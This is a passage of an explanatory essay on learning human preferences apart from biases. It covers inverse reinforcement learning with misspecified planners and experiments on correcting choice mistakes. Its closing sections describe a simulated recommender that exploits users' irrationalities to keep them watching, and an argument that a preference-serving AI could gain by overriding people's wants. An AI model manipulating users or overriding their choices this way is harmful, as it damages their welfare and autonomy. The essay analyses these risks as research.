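If assuming the wrong bias does so much harm, it might be better not to assume one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself from behaviour. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who explains the same behaviour by hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

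Since behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. They considered this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. But it doesn't distinguish someone who maximises a reward function from someone who minimises its negative, so each of their two algorithms relies on a further assumption:

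- **Known rewards.** The observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The algorithm trains a neural network to predict the person's behaviour in those tasks from the rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the behaviour in the remaining tasks.
- **Near-rationality.** The observer doesn't know any of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The algorithm first trains the network to imitate a simulated rational planner, and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

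Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The people were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and each kind was simulated with and without random error. The algorithms had 8,000 examples of behaviour for each. Shah and colleagues scored the algorithms by how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

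The algorithm with known rewards scored 89.5% on average, and the one that assumed near-rationality scored 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed everybody was Boltzmann-rational and 67.0% when it assumed everybody was perfectly rational. The assumption of near-rationality was essential, because the algorithm that used it scored only 2.6% without its initial training on a rational planner.

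Shah and colleagues concluded that these gains from learning the bias were much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which only approximates planning. When the person was rational, an inference method that used exact planning scored 98.1%, while the algorithm with known rewards scored 86.9%.

Their averages favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact method also did well on hyperbolic discounters without random error, scoring above 96%. But its average over all the simulated people was 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms, although it beat them for people who resembled the assumed planner. Shah and colleagues point out that the score was also lenient towards wrong assumptions. If a person eventually reaches the most valuable square, an observer who assumes perfect rationality can identify that square. A planner that walks there and stays then earns nearly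 the maximum, even if the observer is wrong about the value of every other square.

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a general framework for deciding what to assume and what to learn. Their planner takes parameters that can include the person's wants, discount factor and beliefs about how the world works. An inverse planner infers those parameters from behaviour. The researcher fixes some of them as a standard and learns the rest, so the result describes the person relative to that standard.

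Jarrett and colleagues also divide the planner into a part that turns observations into beliefs and a part that turns beliefs into actions, and either part can be flawed. A doctor who orders too few tests may seem overconfident about diagnoses if the researcher assumes that the doctor's goal is to cure patients. If the researcher instead assumes that the doctor's beliefs are accurate, the same behaviour may look like a dislike of testing. The framework makes the researcher's choice of assumption explicit, but it doesn't determine which choice is right.

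### Which errors an observer can get away with

Simulations cover only the biases that somebody programs. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead proved which differences between the assumed planner and the real one are harmless. Suppose the person has planner g and reward function R, and the observer assumes planner f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R′ for which

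f(R′) = g(R).

Skalse and Abate consider two standards for whether R′ is good enough. The weaker standard requires R′ and R to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The pattern of the errors doesn't matter. The observer meets the stronger standard only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, although the observer can be wrong about λ.

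The difference between the standards matters when a helper has to make trade-offs. A person might pick the better of two options 60% of the time, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with λ = 1 would then infer the same difference in value for every choice, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The observer would correctly identify the better option in each choice, but would think that a choice between two brands of salt matters as much as a choice between two operations. A helper who relied on these estimates and could get only one of the two choices right would have no reason to prioritize the operation.

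The short-sighted viewer doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because they usually take the worse action. Chan and colleagues found that unrecognised short-sightedness misleads an observer, as one would expect from this theorem.

An observer who assumes perfect rationality fares worst, since no error in that assumption is harmless. Skalse and Abate also examined a third common model, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. By the stronger standard, the only harmless error in that model is getting the size of the bonus wrong.

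None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This is a serious problem, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor may not give nearly the right ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and a reward function is at distance 1 from its negative. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the observer can't rule out an error of any size below 0.5 in the inferred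 reward function.

Suppose someone is indifferent to taking a loan that brings a reward of X today and costs Y tomorrow. Their discount factor is 0.99, so X = 0.99Y. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 concludes that X = 0.98Y. The behaviour doesn't determine the size of Y, so the observer might settle on Y = 1,000 and X = 980. A helper who later combined these figures with the correct discount factor would value the loan at 980 − 990 = −10, an error proportional to Y. The helper would then sacrifice a lunch worth 4 to spare the person a loan they are indifferent to.

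Wrong probabilities cause similar problems. Someone who sets out for a café that is open on 95% of days may value lunch there at 4, which makes the trip worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 on average. Or they may care nothing for lunch and value finding the café closed at 76, which also makes the trip worth 3.8, because 0.05 × 76 = 3.8. The two explanations give the same value only if the chance of closure is exactly 5%. If it is 6%, the trip is worth 3.76 under the first explanation and 4.56 under the second.

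Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who is slightly wrong about the policy, for example because they have seen only a sample of the person's behaviour. For any planner that responds smoothly to changes in the reward function, including the Boltzmann-rational one, two nearly identical policies can come from nearly opposite reward functions. With λ = 1, a person who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time, so an observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point can infer the opposite preference.

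This last result is less alarming than it sounds because Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't account for the strength of preferences. The reversal counts as a complete failure, even though a person who barely prefers tea loses almost nothing by getting coffee. The loan case is more serious because the observer invents a strong preference, but it depends on the observer choosing enormous rewards that cancel out, when small ones would explain the behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, and warn that the limits must not exclude the true one. A longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), extends some of these results to wider classes of planners.

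Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, although they also started with a negative result. They measure the error in the assumed planner by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a person takes action a with probability π(a) and the observer's model gives it the probability m(a), this is

D = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/m(a)).

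If someone takes one of two options 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, D is about 0.04. A perfect model has a D of 0.

Hong and colleagues proved that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown θ determines whether low or high numbers pay better. The person picks 1, so the observer concludes that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and people with such a low θ are extremely attracted to numbers very close to 1. The observer's model leaves out this attraction, but it is still almost exactly right about how people choose overall because the attraction affects such a narrow range of numbers.

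Nobody is likely to have a bias located exactly where the observer happens to have data, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases improbable in practice. They therefore looked for a condition that excludes them. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of an action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c as the reward parameters change. Informally, once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better never makes them switch to vanilla. If it holds for both the person and the model, then on average

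(error in the reward parameters)² ≤ (2/c) × D,

with D averaged over the situations that the person encounters. Improving the model then lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

The condition can fail in quite ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up is the best action if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. The limit can also be too high to be useful. For a short-sighted person, they prove that D is at most

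2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)],

where γ and γ′ are the assumed and real discount factors. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 200, which rules out almost nothing.

Hong and colleagues' experimental results are more encouraging than this figure. In one set of experiments, a simulated person on a grid could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias when inferring the value of the goal. Small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred value, with no sudden jumps.

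Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players as a group, and had an observer infer the pad's position from the program's behaviour. The observer's error fell as they changed its model of the player from a near-perfect one to the imitation. By the end, however, the observer had an advantage that no observer of a real person has, because its model was the same program that had produced the behaviour.

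Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its numbers but not how it ranks policies. A very small reward function is also numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. They also object to the assumption that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases.

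This assumption explains much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues' observer estimates only one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it cannot invent an enormous loan. Skalse and Abate's observer considers every possible reward function. Their theorems are therefore a better guide to the risks of inferring everything a person wants, while Hong and colleagues' results are more useful for narrow tasks in which the observer already knows roughly what people want.

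### Recent attempts to allow for wrong planners

Newer work confirms that more data doesn't correct a wrong planner. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour fits a reward function slightly different from the true one. With more demonstrations, the observer's estimate approaches that function instead of the true one, so some error always remains. If the observer is wrong only about the noise, the estimate is a rescaled version of the true reward function. The analysis excludes people who make no random errors, because their rewards can't be identified without that randomness. Chan and colleagues' two-option proof depends on the same fact.

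Other researchers keep the Boltzmann-rational model but no longer give a person a single level of noise, set by λ. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with systems that learn from people's judgements of a machine's responses. Earlier methods gave less weight to all judgements in settings where people tend to be biased, including those of people who avoided the bias. The new method instead adjusts λ for each response. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), λ varies between the features of a task, because a person demonstrating it to a robot may attend carefully to one feature and forget another. The robot asks for further demonstrations focused on the neglected features, and the method assumes that both sets of demonstrations reflect the same wants but different levels of attention. The researchers chose the high and low values of λ using simulated human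 feedback, so it is uncertain how well those values suit real people.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time. Someone who is still learning a task acts differently as they get better at it, and an observer who assumes a fixed policy could mistake the improvement for a change in what they want. Hong and colleagues had also simulated learners, by stopping a program's training early, but each learner's skill stayed fixed.

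### What simulation cannot test

Chan and colleagues say they didn't test the biases they studied on people because researchers can't give a volunteer one bias and remove all the others, or look up the volunteer's reward function to check an inference against it. They could ask volunteers what they want, but the answers might also be biased. If the researchers misjudged those biases, they would misjudge what the volunteers want and couldn't tell from the results.

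A simulation avoids this problem because its authors write the reward function themselves. They also write the planner as a separate piece of code, so the simulation can't provide evidence that a real person has a reward function, or that a person's wants and planner are separate. In Chan and colleagues' random worlds, the correct reward function is also always among the 64 candidates, but someone observing a real person may never have considered what that person wants.

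Even the Lunar Lander experiment, which used real players, has a built-in reward, because the game sets the goal of landing on the pad. If a player crashed on purpose for fun, Hong and colleagues' analysis would attribute the crash to a misjudgment of gravity.

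## Experiments that ask people which of their choices were mistakes

Researchers can ask people which of their choices were mistakes instead of simulating people. Some describe a stranger's behaviour and ask people to explain it, while others show people their own choices and let them revise those choices. Both methods rely on the normative assumption that people are good judges of error once they stop to think.

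### Explaining a stranger's lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) compared a computer program's explanations of a simulated person's walk to lunch with ordinary people's explanations. The small map had a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same donut store. The walker was Boltzmann-rational but could be wrong about which places were open, and could discount hyperbolically, dividing any reward due in d steps by 1 + kd.

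Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds on the way. Evans and colleagues call walkers naive if they don't foresee this and sophisticated if they do. Suppose k is 1, lunch at the café is worth 10 and a donut is worth 4. One donut branch is 3 steps away. The other is 4 steps away, on the direct 6-step route to the café. At the start, the café is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and a donut at the nearer branch is worth 4/4 = 1, so a naive walker sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, a donut is worth 4 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so the naive walker goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees this and takes a 7-step route that avoids the branch. At the start, the café by that route is worth 10/8 = 1.25, which is still more than the nearer donut's 1.

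The naive walk is wasteful whatever the walker wants, because someone who wanted a donut should have gone to the nearer branch and someone who wanted the café should have kept walking. Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to weigh combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting and random error that could have produced the walk. It can reach a conclusion because they gave it a short list of planners that all pursue rewards. They left out the minimising and indifferent planners, which cause the problems in the proofs.

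In the first of three experiments, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated walk. They had already seen two walks suggesting that the walker liked the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. Of the four explanations they rated, giving in to temptation scored highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one.

The second experiment gave people no such background. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the naive walk in their own words and 40 to explain the sophisticated one. Participants favoured explanations based on false beliefs (the walker didn't know about the nearer branch) and simple preferences (the walker liked the second branch better) over temptation. The program's three most plausible explanations of each walk were the same as the participants'. Temptation scored low in the program because it fits only a narrow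 range of preferences. In the example above, the naive walker would pass the second branch if a donut were worth less than about 3.3, and would go straight to the first if it were worth more than about 5.7.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker choose donuts twice and reach the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought the walker did. A version of the program that left out time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts, the more frequent choice.

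Evans and colleagues present these two figures as agreeing, but 54% of 50 is 27 people, which is not a clear majority. The figures also measure different things, since one is the program's confidence and the other is the share of people who gave a particular answer. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply infer a preference for whatever somebody chooses most often, because about half of the participants didn't.

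These experiments support the claim that people distinguish what somebody wants from how well they pursue it. They can't show that the distinction is correct, because the walker had no actual wants to check people's answers against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Arguing with people about the Allais choices

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between hypothetical gambles, and Savage's choices violated a principle of his own theory. Savage thought it over, changed his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error.

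Savage's sure-thing principle holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. The Allais choices described earlier can be written as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
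| Second choice, safer | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical, so by Savage's principle anyone who takes the safe option in the first should take the safer one in the second. But Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first and the riskier one in the second.

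In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage had. They gave 29 people choices of this kind, with no real money at stake. People who had violated the principle then read an argument for it, people who had followed it read Allais's argument against it, and everyone chose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

A sample of 29 is small, and people may not think hard about imaginary money. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, report that two recent studies with many more participants reached the same result. One, run from the University of Osnabrück, paid 147 people according to their choices. Sixty of them violated the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, though 65 people had switched. Of the 60 who began by violating the principle, 32 switched to following it after reading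 Savage's argument. Of the 87 who began by following it, 33 switched to violating it after reading Allais's.

People can violate the principle in Allais's direction or in reverse, by taking the risky option first and the safer one second. The two violations were about equally common at first, but after the arguments, 50 people chose as Allais would have and 11 chose the reverse. More than half of those who started with the reverse pattern switched to following the principle.

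The reverse pattern therefore looks like a planner error, since people tend to drop it when somebody points it out. The case for calling Allais's own pattern an error is much weaker, because more people adopted it on reflection than abandoned it. Part of this difference may be because the reverse pattern has no well-known defence and the researchers didn't offer one. Some of those who kept Allais's pattern may also not have understood Savage's argument. The switching is also a problem for anyone who hopes to define values by what people would endorse after reflection, since what they endorsed depended partly on which argument they had read.

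### Letting people overrule their own choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people judge their choices by rules they had already accepted, rather than by an expert's argument. They count a choice as a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after fully understanding the rule and how the choice breaks it. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

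Participants first saw rules drawn as diagrams, in which coloured circles stood for gambles paying up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine their choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that their payment might depend on the decision. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would get A rather than C. To catch people who would agree to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in control rules, each the reverse of a real one. The control for transitivity would give this person C rather than A. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each real rule and about 10% accepted each control.

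Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, the computer displayed each conflict between a participant's choices and the rules they had accepted. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule violated it 30% of the time and those who hadn't violated it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the 468 conflicts with real rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. The results varied a great deal between rules:

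| Rule | Accepted it | Violated it, among those who accepted | Conflicts where they changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't pick doesn't change your choice | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given prize | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
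| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change your choice | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both gambles share doesn't change your choice | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency: choose the same way every time | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

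(In the few remaining cases, participants changed both or made a change that didn't resolve the conflict.)

The first rule is the revealed preference test from the tea, coffee and juice example. People who failed that test mostly treated the failure as a mistake and corrected it when real money was at stake. This is good evidence of a planner error distinct from a preference, although it depends on Nielsen and Rehbeck's assumption that the second decision is better because the person has more information. But the same planner produces both decisions, and a person may change a choice just to look consistent. The control rules give some idea of how often this happens. When participants resolved a conflict by changing only the choices or only the rule, they changed the choices 79% of the time for real rules and 36% of the time for control rules.

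The method also seems to miss errors, judging by the figures for dominance. The simplest violation of dominance is taking a 40% chance of $10 over a 50% chance of $10, a mistake for anyone who wants more money. Yet participants left about half of these conflicts unresolved. They probably didn't want the worse gamble, and may have been tired or failed to see the problem. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants faced more conflicts on average, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

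Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people on independence, the rule that the Allais choices violate. This time, 75% accepted the rule and 25% accepted its reverse. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its reverse. The corrections therefore don't show that people found independence especially convincing.

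The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles meant to measure whether people stop to think. Of those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule, compared with 27% and 30% of those with above-average scores. If people violated independence simply out of carelessness, we would expect the more reflective participants to correct their choices more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the pattern is only a correlation and hard to interpret.

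Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data. The original tests treated each choice as independent evidence, although every participant made many choices, and gave more weight to rules with more test questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for both and examined each rule separately. Irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only rules whose violations people corrected reliably more often than violations of their controls. This narrows a widely cited result. Of 86 later papers that Bayle and colleagues examined, 55 cite the original study as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them.

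They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted and violated the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants also accepted the reverse rule, so many of them may not have understood the rules or paid attention.

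For the other four rules, Bayle and colleagues suggest that some violations are too complicated for people to recognise. They also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it. The first explanation describes a planner error that the person can't see, and the second describes a want, or at least a considered view about risk, but a choice that somebody leaves unchanged fits both. The laboratory data also contain only 16 violations of the control for dominance and 7 of the control for consistency, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. More data may settle some of this, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that have tried to tell mistaken violations from intentional ones.

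### Prices that follow a random number

Anchoring, which hardly anyone defends, seems a clearer case of error. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported the best-known experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would buy various products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random draw set the actual price, and students whose limit was at least that high bought the product, so they had no reason to misstate their limits.

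Students with higher numbers offered more. According to Quirk's, a trade magazine for market researchers, the correlations between the number and the offer ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Squaring these figures implies that an irrelevant number accounted for 10% to 27% of the variation in offers.

Later results were mixed. For *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran four experiments on what people would pay for ordinary goods and what they would accept to sell them. Collins quotes their conclusion in *Replicating anchoring effects* that anchoring was very weak for goods and absent for gambles.

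Maniadis and two other economists also announced that they had failed to replicate one of the original studies. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. A replication can miss statistical significance without contradicting the original, for example if its margin of error includes the original effect. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the wider evidence on anchoring as inconsistent for preferences but strong for classic tasks, in which people estimate numbers.

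Armstrong and Mindermann cite the social security experiment to show how much information it takes to describe human bias. It is a poor example if the effect on prices is usually close to zero, but if the effect really does vary with the product and the procedure, describing it takes even more information than they realized, which strengthens their point.

The experiments are also weaker evidence of a planner error than they appear. Unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, these participants had no chance to revise their offers, so the judgment that they made a mistake comes from observers. And if somebody had no idea what a box of chocolates was worth to them until they saw a number, the number didn't cause an error, because they had no real valuation for it to pull them away from. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the original researchers Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports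 that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample of it, which fits the view that people construct some preferences on the spot.

### Predicting choices without finding the mistakes

Other researchers try to predict choices as accurately as possible, without asking which ones were mistakes. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on choices between gambles. They wrote theories of choice as formulas with adjustable parts and used neural networks to find the versions that predicted best. Their method recovered several theories that psychologists had already proposed and found a new one that was more accurate. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson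 and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on over 90,000 decisions in two-player games. It predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

A formula can predict perfectly without separating wants from errors. Suppose somebody values a chance p of winning £x at exactly p²x pounds, so that a 50% chance of £100 is worth £25 to them. On one explanation, they want money in proportion to the amount but treat every probability as if it were its square:

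0.5² × 100 = 25.

On another, they handle probabilities correctly, but the reward they get from money is its square root:

0.5 × √100 = 5 = √25.

The two explanations predict the same choices between gambles that each have a single prize, so no number of these choices could tell them apart. But they differ on which choices are mistakes. If this person takes a certain £40 over a 50% chance of £100, the first explanation implies an error that costs £10 on average. The second implies that they chose correctly, because √40 is about 6.3 and half of √100 is 5.

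Gambles with several prizes can provide evidence for one formula over the other. If the evidence favours the first, in which people give unlikely prizes less weight than their probability, we would still have to decide whether that weighting is a mistake. It is a mistake if a rational person maximises expected reward, but it can be rational under Buchak's decision theory.

In *Centaur* (2024), the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and his colleagues extend the predictive approach far beyond gambling. They point out that even a successful theory of risky choice does not cover how people learn, plan or explore, and argue that psychology needs a single theory of the whole mind. As a step towards one, they trained a large language model on written records of 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. They named it Centaur and presented it as a model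 of human cognition.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people reach their choices. The same method could model data that had nothing to do with thinking, or that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's answers isn't enough to show that a model works as people do, because a system that doesn't think could produce the same outputs as one that does. It adds that artificial neural networks differ fundamentally from brains, even though both are called "neural".

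Even if Centaur's defenders can answer these objections, a system like Centaur would at best supply a person's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a whole policy doesn't reveal the reward function, which is needed to identify mistakes. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still not identify what they value.

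A model trained on people's words could also predict that the smoker will say "I wish I could stop". But we need a normative assumption to treat this remark as a better guide to what the smoker wants than the smoking itself, just as we did with the late-night viewer's regret.

Accurate prediction helps separate bias from noise. If a model can predict from the details of a gamble which way people will depart from maximizing expected reward, those departures aren't purely random. They could still come from either a bias or an unusual preference.

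Prediction could also make experiments like Nielsen and Rehbeck's much shorter. A model trained on enough revisions might estimate which choices a person would take back, without tiring them with hundreds of conflicts. Researchers would still have to decide whether taking a choice back means it was a mistake. The model would also learn from people who don't notice when a gamble they chose is dominated, so it would probably predict that others will leave the same errors uncorrected.

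## Apps and recommendation systems that serve wants or exploit errors

A company that runs a video app can see what people watch but not what they want. Any observer of behaviour has this problem, but the company also chooses what people see next. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender illustrates what an app's recommender could do with information about people's errors as well as their wants.

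### The simulated recommender

Every day, Gorman and Armstrong's program picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user. Its only goal is for the user to watch it to the end. Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video. Five measure features related to preferences, such as genre, storyline and characters, and the other five measure features related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers and listicles. Ten matching numbers describe the user, five for what they enjoy and five for how susceptible they are to each trick.

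Write Δ_R for the distance between the video and the user on the preference features, and Δ_p for the distance on the irrationality features. The probability that the user watches the whole video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

The user's reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², and the reward for doing something else is 0. Watching therefore benefits the user only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. The irrationality features affect whether the user watches but not the reward for watching.

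Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. When the program had all ten of the user's numbers, users watched about 77% of its videos and their average reward was about −2.4. For comparison, they simulated a program that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences. Users watched only about 46% of those videos, but their average reward was about +3.

Other versions of the program had to learn some or all of the numbers from what the user watched. A version that started with none of them got fewer than 40% of its videos watched at first. Versions that started with only the preferences or only the irrationalities did better than that and as well as each other. The version that started with the preferences did the least harm at first and more as it learned the irrationalities, while the one that started with the irrationalities did the reverse. As all three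 versions learned, their results approached those of the program that had all the numbers from the start, including its average reward of −2.4.

### Whether knowing errors is the danger

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their preferences, however powerful the system is. They argue that a system that knows only people's preferences has to offer them some of what they want to achieve its goals, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can only exploit those irrationalities.

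The simulation illustrates this argument but doesn't test it. The two sets of features enter the formula for watching in the same way, so swapping their labels wouldn't change how many videos people watch. They differ only in the formula for reward, where Gorman and Armstrong chose to count preferences alone.

The simulation also suggests that a program's goal matters more than its knowledge. A program designed to help the user could use knowledge of the user's irrationalities to help more. Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.04 and Δ_p² = 1. It would give the user a reward of 6, but the user has only a 35% chance of watching it, so recommending it is worth about 2.1 on average. Another video, with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.5, would give a reward of 5 and has a 58% chance of being watched, so recommending it is worth about 2.9. A helpful program given only the user's preferences would recommend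 the first video, while one also given the irrationalities would recommend the second.

Getting people to watch videos can help or harm them, depending on what they would otherwise be doing. If the averages count skipped videos as 0, users of the program that knows everything lose about 3.1 for each video they watch, since 0.77 × −3.1 ≈ −2.4. Users of the program that serves preferences gain about 6.5 per video watched. Suppose the alternative to watching is worse by 20, perhaps because these are exercise videos and users would otherwise sit still all day. The rewards per watched video become 16.9 and 26.5. Multiplying these by the share of videos watched gives averages of 0.77 × 16.9 ≈ 13.0 and 0.46 × 26.5 ≈ 12.2. The manipulative program is then slightly better for its users because it gets them to exercise more often.

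The labels are another difficulty. Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance to treat genre as a preference and cliffhangers as an irrationality, but plenty of people enjoy cliffhangers. In the simulation, a user with a susceptibility of 0.2 is less likely to watch a video that scores 0.9 for cliffhangers than one that scores 0.2, and someone with a mild taste for cliffhangers would behave the same way. With enough viewing records, an observer could estimate all ten of a user's numbers but could not tell which five of the ten features matter to the user, out of 252 possible combinations.

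The labels also miss some of what Gorman and Armstrong's own definition counts as irrational. A perfectly rational user would watch every video with Δ_R² below 0.1 and none above it. If we delete the irrationality features from the formula, the user still watches 74% of videos with Δ_R² = 0.3 and loses 20 in reward on each, so the user's planner deviates far from the rational one even without those features.

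### When a helper gains by taking over

The recommender harms people because its goal differs from theirs. In an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences could also have a reason to override them.

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with advertising. A system might show people manipulative adverts, see that they buy the product, and conclude that they like it. An informative advert may sell just as much. Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to distinguish the two kinds of advert, as they do with coercion.

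But a helper is never completely sure what people want. Suppose it is 99% sure that forcing someone to behave differently would leave their wants, R, unchanged. There is a 1% chance that the interference would give them a new reward function, Rᵃ, which the forced behaviour satisfies perfectly. Write ε for this small chance and πᵃ for the forced behaviour. If the person is rational and the helper leaves them alone, they get V\*(R). If the helper interferes, the expected total is

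ε V\*(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) V(πᵃ, R).

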